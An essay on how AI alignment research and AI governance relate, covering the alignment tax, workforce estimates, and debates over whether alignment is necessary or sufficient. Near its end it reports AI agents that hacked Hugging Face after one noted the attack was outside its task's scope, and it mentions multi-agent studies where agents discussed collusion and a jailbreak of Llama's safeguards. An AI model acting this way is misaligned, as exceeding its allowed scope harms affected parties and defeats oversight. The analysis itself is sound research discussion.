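# How technical AI alignment research and AI governance research connect in practice

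## The two fields and the division of labour between them

Two fields of research deal with the risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI, as well as research on them. Alignment researchers work mostly with code and models, at AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Governance researchers work mostly with legal texts, policy drafts and officials, at think tanks, universities and government bodies, though AI companies employ them too. "AI safety" is the usual name for both fields together.

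### What the researchers do

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, defined an aligned AI, the goal of the technical field, as one that is trying to do what you want it to do (AXRP podcast, 2021). Misalignment therefore differs from incompetence, such as misreading a medical scan for lack of skill, because a misaligned system has the skill but uses it for something else. Christiano thinks it is reasonable to compare such a system to a bad employee, except that future AI systems may be far more competent than the people they work for. If their goals differ from people's, any compromise may leave people with very little.

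Training on human feedback is the most familiar example of the daily work. A team collects prompts of the kind users write, pays people to write good answers to some of them, and trains the model to imitate those answers. People then compare several of the model's own outputs and pick the better ones. The team uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer, and uses its scores to adjust the first model by trial and error. The method is useful because people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*). Researchers are looking for other methods for tasks where even judging is too hard. In one, called debate, a second AI system argues against the first one's answer, and a person decides who won.

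Other alignment researchers study a model's internals, which is called interpretability. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. Researchers record those numbers while the model answers and look for a pattern that represents something recognisable, such as a person's name or a false statement. They then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. One reason to do this is that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model that might be able to tell a test from real use.

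On the governance side, a lawyer at a think tank might draft a duty on AI developers to report serious incidents. The lawyer has to decide who must report, perhaps every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power, called a threshold. The draft also has to specify what counts as an incident, how many days the developer has to report it, which agency gets the report, whether the public ever sees it, and what the penalty is for not reporting. A loose definition of an incident would bring the agency more trivial reports than it can handle, but developers could read a tight one as excluding everything they saw.

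Another governance researcher might study how states check that other states are keeping a treaty. Under nuclear safeguards, governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure it, seal it and install cameras. An agreement on AI could track advanced chips in a similar way, because they are physical objects and a large data centre is hard to hide. But inspectors who counted the chips would still not know what they had been used to compute.

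Neither field has settled boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include governance proposals in AI safety, and complain that people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal, although that work also aims to prevent harm from AI. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts called "alignment" and argues that a measure can advance alignment in one sense while setting it back in another.

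### The alignment tax

The usual account of how the two fields fit together starts from the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, or the loss of speed or performance, that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

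Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the developer has to run the aligned model twice on every question and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the cost of researchers, computing and paid human feedback. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Leike's rough guess was 5–20% of the cost of developing the underlying model, GPT-3. The third tax is the delay from alignment training, which took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 but about three by the time Leike wrote, because the team could reuse code and data.

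Those numbers come from an early generation of models, and one is a guess, but they show that the tax can fall with practice. It can even be negative, in which case no law is needed to make a company adopt the method. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because the GPT-3 model had not been trained to be helpful.

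Other safety measures may drive customers away. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways too. But customers can easily switch between AI providers, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Leike concludes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot take on a significant tax unless somebody enforces the same standard on all of them. Even a company without rivals would have reasons to avoid the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and a delayed release postpones sales.

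The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways to get safer systems into use: reducing the tax and getting it paid. As a rule of thumb, a developer adopts a safer method when the tax is smaller than the amount the developer is willing or obliged to bear. Technical research reduces the tax, while governance raises the amount developers will bear through laws, standards, liability or pressure from customers. If a rule binds all competitors, nobody loses market share by obeying it.

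MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers, has endorsed this division. It was replying to a critic who had said that leading AI companies will not adopt an outsider's idea about alignment, however brilliant, partly for social reasons. MATS called it useful to separate "lowering the alignment tax" through technical research from "convincing others to pay the alignment tax" through governance. It granted that the two tasks are harder to separate in some scenarios, and named several of its own mentors whose research involves both. It argued that progress on at least one of the two tasks is probably useful, particularly if more organisations devoted to governance exist.

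That last condition matters because a programme that trains mostly technical people relies on somebody else to raise W, and some researchers argue that the whole division fails for this reason. The rule of thumb also fails for systems that nobody yet knows how to align, since T assumes that a method exists. Leike expects today's techniques to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. If alignment research then falls behind, Leike writes, developers would have to slow down or pause, which is "a very difficult coordination problem". A technical problem would then have become a governance problem. Governance can also depend on technical work. An official who wants to know whether a company has really taken on the alignment tax needs a test, and somebody with technical skill has to build it.

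Governance also includes work that has little to do with the alignment tax. In his 2019 talk, which the post *AI alignment landscape* introduces, Christiano treats alignment as one part of "making AI go well" and coping with AI's effects on society as another. A perfectly aligned system would do what its owner wants, even if the owner wants something terrible.

### How many people work in each field

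Governance was for a long time much smaller than the technical field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) counted about 300 full-time workers on the technical side and about 100 on the non-technical side. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave the same total of about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000, and put three quarters of them on the technical side. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) reported that by September 2025 the technical side had doubled to about 600 and the non-technical side had grown fivefold to about 500.

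McAleese listed every organisation that a search turned up, 67 active technical ones and 49 active non-technical ones. McAleese then looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what McAleese calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time workers. "Non-technical" includes advocacy groups, forecasters and a large funder as well as governance researchers. People who knew the organisations disputed individual figures in both directions. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40, compared with 30 in the table. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 technical staff there, compared with McAleese's 10. But an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the table lists with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the work there concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

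The bigger gap in the figures is that they leave out people who work on safety without calling it that, or who spend only part of their week on it. These include academics who study language models in general, and people at Chinese institutes and in "responsible AI" groups at American universities. McAleese agreed that the figures describe staff at AI safety organisations, which is a proxy for the size of the field.

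The non-technical side probably grew less than fivefold. At McAleese's own fitted growth rate of about 30% a year, 100 people would become about 220 in three years. In McAleese's table, roughly 290 of the non-technical workers belong to organisations that already existed in 2022. Either those organisations almost tripled in size or, more likely, the earlier count missed many of their staff. The public-sector organisations are certainly new. The European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart were all founded in 2023 or 2024, and together they account for 85 of the non-technical posts.

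Later estimates are higher and looser. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, considers 1,100 a likely undercount and puts the number of people focused on the most important risks at "a few thousand", without dividing them by field. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, looked only at AI companies. According to the commentary *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15 technical and 10 governance workers a few months earlier. Hiring cannot plausibly explain a gap that size. Olson did not define "safety role", which may well include staff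 who moderate content or handle abuse by users.

The next cohort is mostly going into research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate of around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows in everything else. The estimate comes from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and support newcomers. Some of the research fellows will study policy, so the figures don't exactly match the split between alignment and governance.

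### Where the fields meet

Six organisations appear in both of McAleese's tables, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, so people in the two fields often share an employer. Rules and market pressure influence whether companies adopt alignment methods. Engineers build tools that let regulators check whether developers are following rules, which is part of technical AI governance. Company policies and laws use tests that researchers designed to study models, and a result can trigger a duty. Officials learn of findings through expert reports, and the two fields also work together directly when governments hire researchers or teams mix lawyers with engineers. Governments and companies also decide who gets money, computing power and access to the most capable models, which determines what alignment research people can do.

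## The argument that alignment work helps only through institutions

The division of labour that MATS endorsed, in which alignment researchers make safer methods cheaper while other people get companies to use them, assumes that technical progress is valuable whoever receives it. Several researchers reject that assumption. They argue that whether an alignment method protects anyone or makes matters worse depends on the companies, governments and users who end up with it. They disagree about much else. One version of the argument rests on the belief that developers can probably already align AI systems well enough, and another on the belief that nobody will ever be able to guarantee alignment.

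### Who receives the research

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) argues that no field of technical research is certain to help humanity, though many technical researchers would like to find one so that they need not think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. His premises are that people can misuse any technical advance, including an advance in safety, and that AI companies put alignment methods to commercial use almost at once, which speeds up AI development as a whole. He concludes that researchers cannot tell whether a result will help until they have a "social model", meaning an account of who will receive the result and what those people will do with it.

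Critch gives three examples to support the premise about misuse. An AI that obeys its user will also help a user build an unsafe AI, for instance by writing the code. An AI that tells the truth will answer that user's questions correctly. Interpretability helps developers improve their models faster, which may make a race between companies worse. One reader of the post thought a dictator was a better example, since an AI that always accepts correction from its operators could help a dictator enforce their rule.

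The commercial premise is consistent with InstructGPT's popularity in OpenAI's tests. A method that makes a model do what people want also makes it worth buying, and companies use the same method to improve their own engineering tools. Critch doesn't think the resulting speed is entirely bad. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the public could start coming to grips with it. He also accepts that delay has a danger of its own. If computing power accumulated for years before somebody invented very capable AI, the new system could suddenly use all of it. Critch therefore doesn't ask people to stop alignment research, only to stop assuming that it is safe by definition.

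One reader conceded that alignment research isn't certain to help but argued that it can still be a very good bet. The reader compared two ways in which AI might destroy the world: its developers fail to specify a goal that leaves the world intact, or it faithfully obeys the wrong people. Somebody who thinks the first danger is much larger has good reason to work on making AI obedient without studying who will use it, because more obedience helps in expectation, possibly even if it also brings powerful AI sooner. The reader complained that Critch had drawn out the consequences of one set of beliefs about AI and presented them as an error in other people's reasoning. The complaint is fair, because Critch shows that alignment research can do harm but does not estimate how often it will, and the reader's bet depends on how often it does.

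Other readers looked for a kind of alignment to which the argument would not apply. One suggested aligning AI with human flourishing instead of with its user's wishes. Critch shared that aim, but answered that nobody could check whether a purely technical project served it without a model of how individuals, businesses and governments would use the results. RogerDearnaley, in *All of RogerDearnaley's Comments + Replies*, proposed value learning as a possible exception. A value-learning AI would research what humans value and adopt its findings as its goal. If human values are facts fixed by evolution, the AI might reach much the same goal no matter who started the project. RogerDearnaley admitted that these are strong assumptions, and agreed that most alignment techniques could have very different long-term results in North Korea and in North America.

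An exchange between two readers about BadLlama may support Critch better than the post's own examples. BadLlama showed how to get around the safeguards of Llama, the language model that Meta publishes for anyone to download. One reader cited it, along with tests for dangerous capabilities, as technical work that is overwhelmingly positive because it makes people take safety more seriously. The other replied that the work was positive because its results were public. If a single shady company had kept the same findings to itself, they would have been a guide to disabling the safeguards.

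### Two conditions for alignment to be enough

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025), the computer scientist Stephen Casper argues that alignment would be sufficient only if two conditions held. First, no catastrophe could come from systemic effects, which are harms that nobody chose and that build up from interactions among AI systems, companies and governments. Second, the people who control AI would have to be reliably benevolent and responsible. Casper considers both conditions highly uncertain.

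Casper's doubts about the people in control come from how he expects AI to spread. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise it or many actors will get it. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely because power sits in complex global structures that are hard to overthrow. Nuclear weapons might have let one country control the world in the 1940s, but none did. He concludes that AI will probably spread as earlier technologies have. With many developers at the frontier, some will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and an aligned AI would do what they wanted.

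Casper uses nuclear technology to show what a world with solved alignment could look like. Power stations and bombs both reliably do what their users want, whether that is producing energy or destroying cities. Casper says engineers have "virtually solved" the technical problem, and he is glad that disasters at power stations are rare. But people still live under the threat of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Casper added that getting through the dangerous 1960s did not make the world safe afterwards. This is why he calls AI safety neverending. He wants the field to focus mainly on government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

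The nuclear analogy illustrates that reliable technology does not bring safety on its own, but it takes the reliability for granted. Deterrence and arms control only make sense if governments decide when a bomb goes off, and a treaty could do little about a stockpile that detonated unpredictably. Casper and his critics disagree about whether AI is, or will become, that reliable.

The main critic in the comments was Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose side of the debate appears in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. He first denied that alignment researchers hold the view Casper seemed to be attacking. Byrnes said that he often raises non-technical problems in public, and that practically every researcher he could think of who works on aligning very advanced AI also talks about governance and competitive races. Casper, who comments as scasper, replied that he was judging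 by what people do, and that most of those who work on interpretability, deception and the alignment of more advanced systems act as if a technical solution would suffice. Byrnes called this circular because it selects a group by its technical work and then uses that work as evidence of what the group believes. Byrnes has the stronger argument here, since people who do only technical work may still think governance is necessary. Casper also attributes the technical focus to the field being full of people trained to solve well-posed technical problems, which could be true whatever they believe.

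Byrnes also insisted that alignment is necessary. If nobody solves it, he wrote, people will eventually have a profitable recipe for building ever more powerful AI systems that do not care whether humans live or die, and more and more people will get hold of it. Casper answered that he did not think better alignment was necessary for safety, and that it was "more likely than not that we're already sufficiently good at it". To support this, he pointed to the essay's question about whether the people who trigger an AI catastrophe would have been following what counted as best safety practice at the time. Judging by the history of war and engineering disasters, he thinks that very unlikely.

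Byrnes agreed that the probability is low but denied that this makes better practices pointless. He drew a comparison with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Biosafety level 4 is the strictest standard of containment, and Byrnes complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses at level 2. He did not think this made inventing level 4 a waste of time. In his view, the world needs some people to invent strict containment and make it cheap and easy to use, others to press laboratories to use it, and others to argue against doing the riskiest research at all. With AI, Byrnes thinks humanity can avoid extinction by never building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Otherwise, somebody has to work out adequate safety practices and somebody has to make sure that the relevant developers follow them. He thinks all of these things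 are very hard to do.

In response to the laboratory comparison, Casper conceded that it was good that level 4 containment exists and said he was not claiming that alignment solutions shouldn't exist. His criticism was aimed at AI companies and their allies, who he thought focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified. That would make the dispute one about how to divide people and money. But this modest conclusion does not fit his claim that current methods are probably good enough. Byrnes told him he should have written two posts, one arguing that technical alignment is easy and one arguing that governance is going badly. Byrnes would have disagreed with the first and agreed with the second.

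In the interview with Shapira, Casper cited three public failures from 2025 and early 2026 to support his view of current methods. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a dangerous degree. Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and later let users undress people in photographs. Casper said researchers had understood the causes of the first two failures by the end of 2023, and xAI could have prevented the third by not giving users that option. He expects 10 or 100 catastrophes from carelessness or malice for every one that happens to a well-meaning developer who follows best practice.

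That ratio is a guess from three cases, and in all of them the company could fix the product after people had complained. Shapira puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, while Casper puts it at 5–10%. Shapira thinks their main disagreement is that Casper expects the world to get another try after a serious mistake, whereas Shapira expects a mistake with superintelligence to be final. Casper agreed that he thinks recovery is more likely than Shapira does. He added that even a sudden takeover would probably start with somebody who had not used the available safeguards, such as a rogue group running a model it had downloaded. If so, there is a strong case for rules on who may build and release such models. But the safeguards would also have to work on superintelligence, and nobody has been able to test that.

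### Whether intelligence would fix the institutions

Another commenter objected to the word "neverending", arguing that AI systems much smarter than people would change politics so much that today's institutional problems would become obsolete. On this view, smarter parties could avoid most coordination failures, so humanity faces a critical period of a few decades at most, during which it hands over to some successor, such as AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence. The commenter considered it largely a technical question whether that successor wants what people want, and concluded that alignment comes first and good institutions follow from it.

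Casper took the commenter to be assuming that normal institutions would lose control and a small regime would take over, which he thinks unlikely. The commenter said this was a misreading. In the commenter's view, institutions would change as they did with the internet and the spread of democracy, only more so, and what matters is whether they make good decisions. The dispute stems from a disagreement about how powerful AI will become. Casper doubts that intelligence can rise without limit, and he told Shapira that years will pass between AI systems becoming able to automate a great deal of work and actually doing it.

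In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk that anticipated much of Casper's essay, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) addresses the same question with a thought experiment. Krueger imagines that everybody wakes up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. He has no idea what would happen, but thinks that current laws and norms could not cope, since many people would begin exploiting flaws that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. He then imagines that only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wakes up smarter, by a factor of a million. The first case represents AI that obeys each user, and might end in something like anarchy. The second represents AI that obeys its developer, and would concentrate power to an extreme degree. Krueger allows that norms might adapt if the change came smoothly. Greater intelligence makes agreements easier to design but also easier to cheat on, and neither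 Krueger nor the commenter has shown which effect would be larger, so the claim that institutional problems will dissolve is no better supported than the claim that they will last forever.

### Whether better alignment can add to the danger

By 2026 Casper had moved from complaining about proportions to opposing some alignment research outright. He told Shapira he was fairly sure he would press a button that halted three lines of work: automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research; scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to judge; and superalignment, which tries to make smarter-than-human systems do what their creators want. He would keep work that removes dangerous abilities from models, which he does himself, and he still spends about half his time on technical safeguards.

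He gives two main reasons. The first is that a company can present alignment as the real safety problem while it builds whatever it was going to build, and so avoid questions about its power and business model. Casper calls this safetywashing, a term for presenting work of little safety value as progress on safety. The second reason is the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use, because cheaper power led people to run more engines. Similarly, a company that thinks its systems have become safer may build more powerful ones and release them sooner.

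Total risk is the number of systems that companies deploy multiplied by the average risk of each. Suppose alignment research halves the risk of each system. Total risk then rises by half if companies respond by deploying three times as many systems, but falls by a quarter if they deploy one and a half times as many. Casper finds it plausible that companies respond strongly enough to raise total risk, but offers no measurement of the response.

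Casper argues that nobody can "make AI safe by making safe AI", and his case study is a pair of image generators that Leike also compared. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022. It had filtered the training data, checked users' requests, kept the model on its own servers and banned accounts that broke the rules. Casper has studied the online trade in fake sexual images and has found no sign that any community regularly used DALL·E 2 to make them. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was about as capable, but anyone could download it, and its makers had trained it on internet data that included a lot of pornography. Other people built further models, datasets and guides on top of it. By 2026, Casper said, making a fake sexual image of a real person took minutes.

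This is good evidence that one careful company cannot protect people from a careless one. But it doesn't support Jevons paradox, because the harm came from a product without the safeguards, which Casper praised OpenAI for having. To show that alignment research backfires, he would need a case where better safeguards led a company or its rivals to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

Krueger calls one way that could happen the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before anyone has reason to trust it, and the company has a large incentive to release it anyway. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. In a world of eight billion people, that is 8,000 deaths on average, and the owner pays for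 none of them. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" for a related reason. It suggests that a developer can pay a set amount and get an aligned system, when much of the expense is in finding out whether the system is safe.

If Krueger's picture is right, however, a little alignment is worse than none and a lot is better than a little, so stopping the research halfway could leave developers at the most dangerous point. Casper supports an international treaty to pause or slow AI development, so he would not mind if developers stopped too. Halting alignment research makes much more sense with such a treaty, because without one companies would go on building more capable systems with less knowledge of how to control them. One of Critch's readers had made a similar point in 2024, writing that keeping their hands clean will be "cold comfort" to researchers if powerful AI arrives without good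 alignment plans. Shapira, who also wants a pause, objected on tactical grounds that it is already hard to persuade the public that alignment teams are not doing enough, and that saying they should do less would make it harder.

### Well-aligned systems, harmful groups

Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence gives Casper's condition about systemic effects its fullest treatment in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). He argues that human values are too varied and changeable to give AI a single fixed target, and that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet even a fixed target in every situation it encounters. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that developers have aligned a system perfectly. Alignment is normally a property of a single system, he argues, but companies release many systems into a society that reacts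 to them, and a group can lack a property that all its members have. He concludes that "alignment does not compose", so developers would have to establish it again for groups of AI systems, and then for the larger society of people, AI systems and institutions.

Some of his examples need only one system. Suppose a police force uses software to decide where to send officers. Officers record more crime in areas where there are more of them, and the software uses those records to send still more officers to the same places. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues which found that this loop can keep intensifying even if officers accurately record the crime wherever they are. Other examples arise because AI makes a task much easier. People could always submit hundreds of objections to a public authority, but few had the time. If AI agents can write them for almost nothing, the authority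 may receive more than it can handle even though each agent is doing exactly what its user legitimately wants.

Researchers have also run experiments on groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues built multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The organisations were better than single agents at reaching business goals, but their solutions did worse on the constitution's ethical principles. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform can push a whole population to the opposite opinion. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal and let them talk privately. Some then pursued conflicting goals, which hurt the group's performance, although agents that discussed colluding did not always do so. Bajaj and colleagues got substantially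 different group decisions just by changing the order in which agents interacted.

Großmann acknowledges that these studies are weak. They define alignment in different ways, and none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The organisations' worse ethical scores could come from flaws that each model already had and that group work brought out. The experiments support the practical warning that testing one agent does not show how a hundred will behave together. The stronger claim, that even perfect alignment would not carry over to a group, rests on the examples and on logic. The example of the flood of objections is enough to make the case, provided that "aligned" means doing what the user wants. Someone who defines an aligned AI as one that acts in the interest of society would say that those agents were misaligned all along. Alignment would then be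 sufficient, but only because the definition includes the whole problem of governing society.

One answer is to align groups as well as individuals. Großmann supports research on this but thinks it moves the problem up a level, because the aligned group still has to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives. Another answer is that approximate alignment is good enough. Großmann agrees for many applications but worries about scale. To illustrate, a system that fails once in a million uses would fail a hundred times a day if people used it a hundred million times a day.

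A harder objection is that alignment research is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad side effect. Großmann replies that nobody can identify the catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes in a complex society can grow and combine. That is true, and it is a reason to monitor the effects of AI after release. But most of his examples are on the scale of an overloaded planning office, and his reply does not show that such problems are catastrophes. Großmann still considers alignment research an important form of risk control that teaches people how models fail, and he writes that it should complement political and institutional measures. He worries that governments will put off those measures while they wait for a technical solution that may never come.

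### A worked example

An example with hypothetical numbers helps show where these people disagree. Suppose that a new alignment method has a 0.5 chance of working. If it works, there is a 0.4 chance that the main developers adopt it, and if they do, a 0.5 chance that people use the resulting systems well. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.10.

| | Works | Adopted | Used well | Success |
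|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Better research | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Wider adoption | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Adding 0.2 to the chance that the method works raises the chance of success by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, which is 0.04. Adding 0.2 to the chance of adoption raises it by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.05. The same improvement helps most where the starting probability is lowest. A difference of 0.01 is too small to justify changing careers, particularly as one improvement might take ten times the resources of the other. Evidence on how often companies adopt such methods matters more than the 0.4, which is invented. In the last row, making both improvements gains 0.11, more than the 0.09 that the two gain separately, because each makes the other more valuable, which is Byrnes's point about the laboratories.

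Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and Casper is about which of the three probabilities is smallest. Byrnes expects alignment to become much harder with future systems, so he would lower the first, the chance that the method works. If it is 0.1, the chance of success starts at 0.02. Better research then triples that to 0.06, while wider adoption raises it only to 0.03. Casper would put the chance that the method works high and the chance of good use low, perhaps at 0.9 and 0.2, which makes the chance of success 0.072. A method certain to work would raise that only to 0.08, but doubling the chance of good use would double it to 0.144.

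The remaining disagreements are about whether to multiply the probabilities at all. Casper's argument from Jevons paradox implies that raising one can lower another. If better research raises the chance of technical success from 0.5 to 0.7, but the extra confidence makes companies reckless and lowers the chance of good use from 0.5 to 0.35, the overall chance of success falls slightly, from 0.1 to 0.098. The commenter who expects smarter systems to fix institutions believes that technical success would raise the other probabilities. If aligned superintelligence raised both adoption and good use to 0.9, the overall chance would be about 0.41, and nearly all the remaining risk would be technical. Großmann would add a factor for how the systems behave as a group and another for how society reacts to them. Both he and Casper would also object to treating safety as something that people achieve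 once. A 98% chance of avoiding disaster each year leaves only about a 36% chance of avoiding it for fifty years.

Critch would point out that the calculation counts every failure as zero, as if misuse were no worse than nothing happening. Suppose that good use of a working method is worth +1 and bad use −1. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and making the method more likely to work adds nothing unless people also become more likely to use it well. But this assumes that the world is fine without the method. Byrnes thinks that powerful AI without alignment ends in disaster. If that outcome is also worth −1, making the method more likely to work helps even when good and bad use are equally likely. So a person's view of alignment research depends heavily on what they expect to happen without it.

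The formula also leaves out the possibility that governments could in principle keep people safe by preventing anyone from building dangerous systems, in which case nobody would need the method. If the chance of that were, for illustration, 0.2, the total chance of success would rise to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.28. Alignment research has no comparable way to succeed without institutions, because somebody always has to adopt its results and decide what to use them for.

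### Necessary but not sufficient

It is well established that alignment is not sufficient, at least in the ordinary sense of AI that does what its operator wants, because the operator may be reckless or malicious. Even Byrnes, the sharpest critic of Casper's essay, never disputed this. The conclusion is still of some use to a researcher choosing between projects, because two methods that work equally well can differ in who will get them and what else they make possible.

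None of the three arguments shows that alignment is unnecessary. Alignment would be unnecessary if the world permanently gave up powerful AI, but Casper expects the technology to spread and tells people to plan for dangerous systems that will eventually exist somewhere. Responsible developers, and governments trying to contain the irresponsible ones, will then need AI systems that reliably follow instructions.

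The claim that current methods are already good enough has the least support. Casper's examples are product failures that companies could correct, and Leike expects today's techniques to stop working on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Großmann cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed it as a case of misalignment. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Casper could answer that a more careful company would have contained the agents, but they would still have recognised a limit and decided to ignore it.

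## When companies adopt alignment methods and when they do not

The worked example above treated adoption as a single probability, but an alignment method has to get through several steps before it reaches a product. Its inventors have to publish it or at least share it, and somebody has to show that it still works on a large model. Managers then have to accept the cost and release a product that includes it. After the release, they have to keep maintaining and paying for the method while competitors try to overtake them.

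### From paper to product

Researchers generally want to publish, but those at a company usually need its permission. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reasons for a company to refuse. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, in which case publishing it helps competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Publishing the details of a defence can help attackers get around it. Research also sometimes goes unpublished because the researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

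*On closed-door AI safety research* describes another possibility, "safety hoarding". A company that expects strict laws might keep a method secret so that it can comply when its competitors can't. It might also want to be known as the only safe developer, or hide a breakthrough because using it would cost too much. These are theories about motives, not documented cases, but Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that AI companies increasingly keep their findings internal.

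A method that worked on a small model next needs a trial on a large one, and whoever allocates a company's researchers and computing power decides whether to run it. Academics often can't run the trial themselves because they lack access to the largest models. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that produce benefits quickly. Debate between AI systems was still speculative in 2024, so it was less attractive to companies than improving the feedback training they already used.

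Executives and product managers then decide whether the alignment tax is acceptable. One forum comment gives three reasons a company might not use a good method: its developers don't care, they care but find the method too inconvenient, or the method would make the product uncompetitive. Outside pressure may be enough to get developers who don't care to adopt a method, and applied research can make a method more convenient. Even strong pressure may fail if the method would make the product uncompetitive.

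Company leaders decide whether a model is ready for release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies' commitments to stop deployment if dangerous abilities appear before suitable safeguards are ready. Outsiders can't always tell whether a company has kept its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored developers on public evidence. It found no public evidence that Scale AI, which evaluates the safety of other developers' models, had evaluated its own product, Donovan, though the company may have done so privately.

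Other businesses also make deployment decisions when they build products on a developer's model through an API, which lets one program use another. Strauss and colleagues warn that many of the safeguards in the ChatGPT and Claude apps may be missing when a business uses the model this way. The business then has to add its own, and there is little published research on how many do.

Finally, safeguards need upkeep. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects developers to update their safeguards as models become more capable. Managers have to keep funding that work, and they have a reason to stop if a rival has looser rules.

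### Whether good ideas spread by themselves

According to a 2025 series of forum posts on AI governance advocacy, good technical ideas mostly get adopted without help because AI developers already want reliable systems, inventors want credit, and other researchers want to use the best techniques available. On this view, the hard part is discovering a method. Policy ideas, by contrast, face opposition from companies that expect to lose by them, and a congressional aide may have only 20 or 30 minutes a year to consider any one proposal. The posts express the value of governance work as roughly Q × P, the quality of the ideas times the power of the advocacy behind them, so even a brilliant proposal has no value if nobody promotes it.

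The claim comes from posts arguing for more lobbying, by a writer who admits that technical alignment is not their field. It also applies only to methods that come "at an affordable price". According to the same post, competition prevents developers from holding back a model by even three weeks to test it properly. If so, a method that delays a release by a month doesn't meet that condition, and it would need advocates just as a law does.

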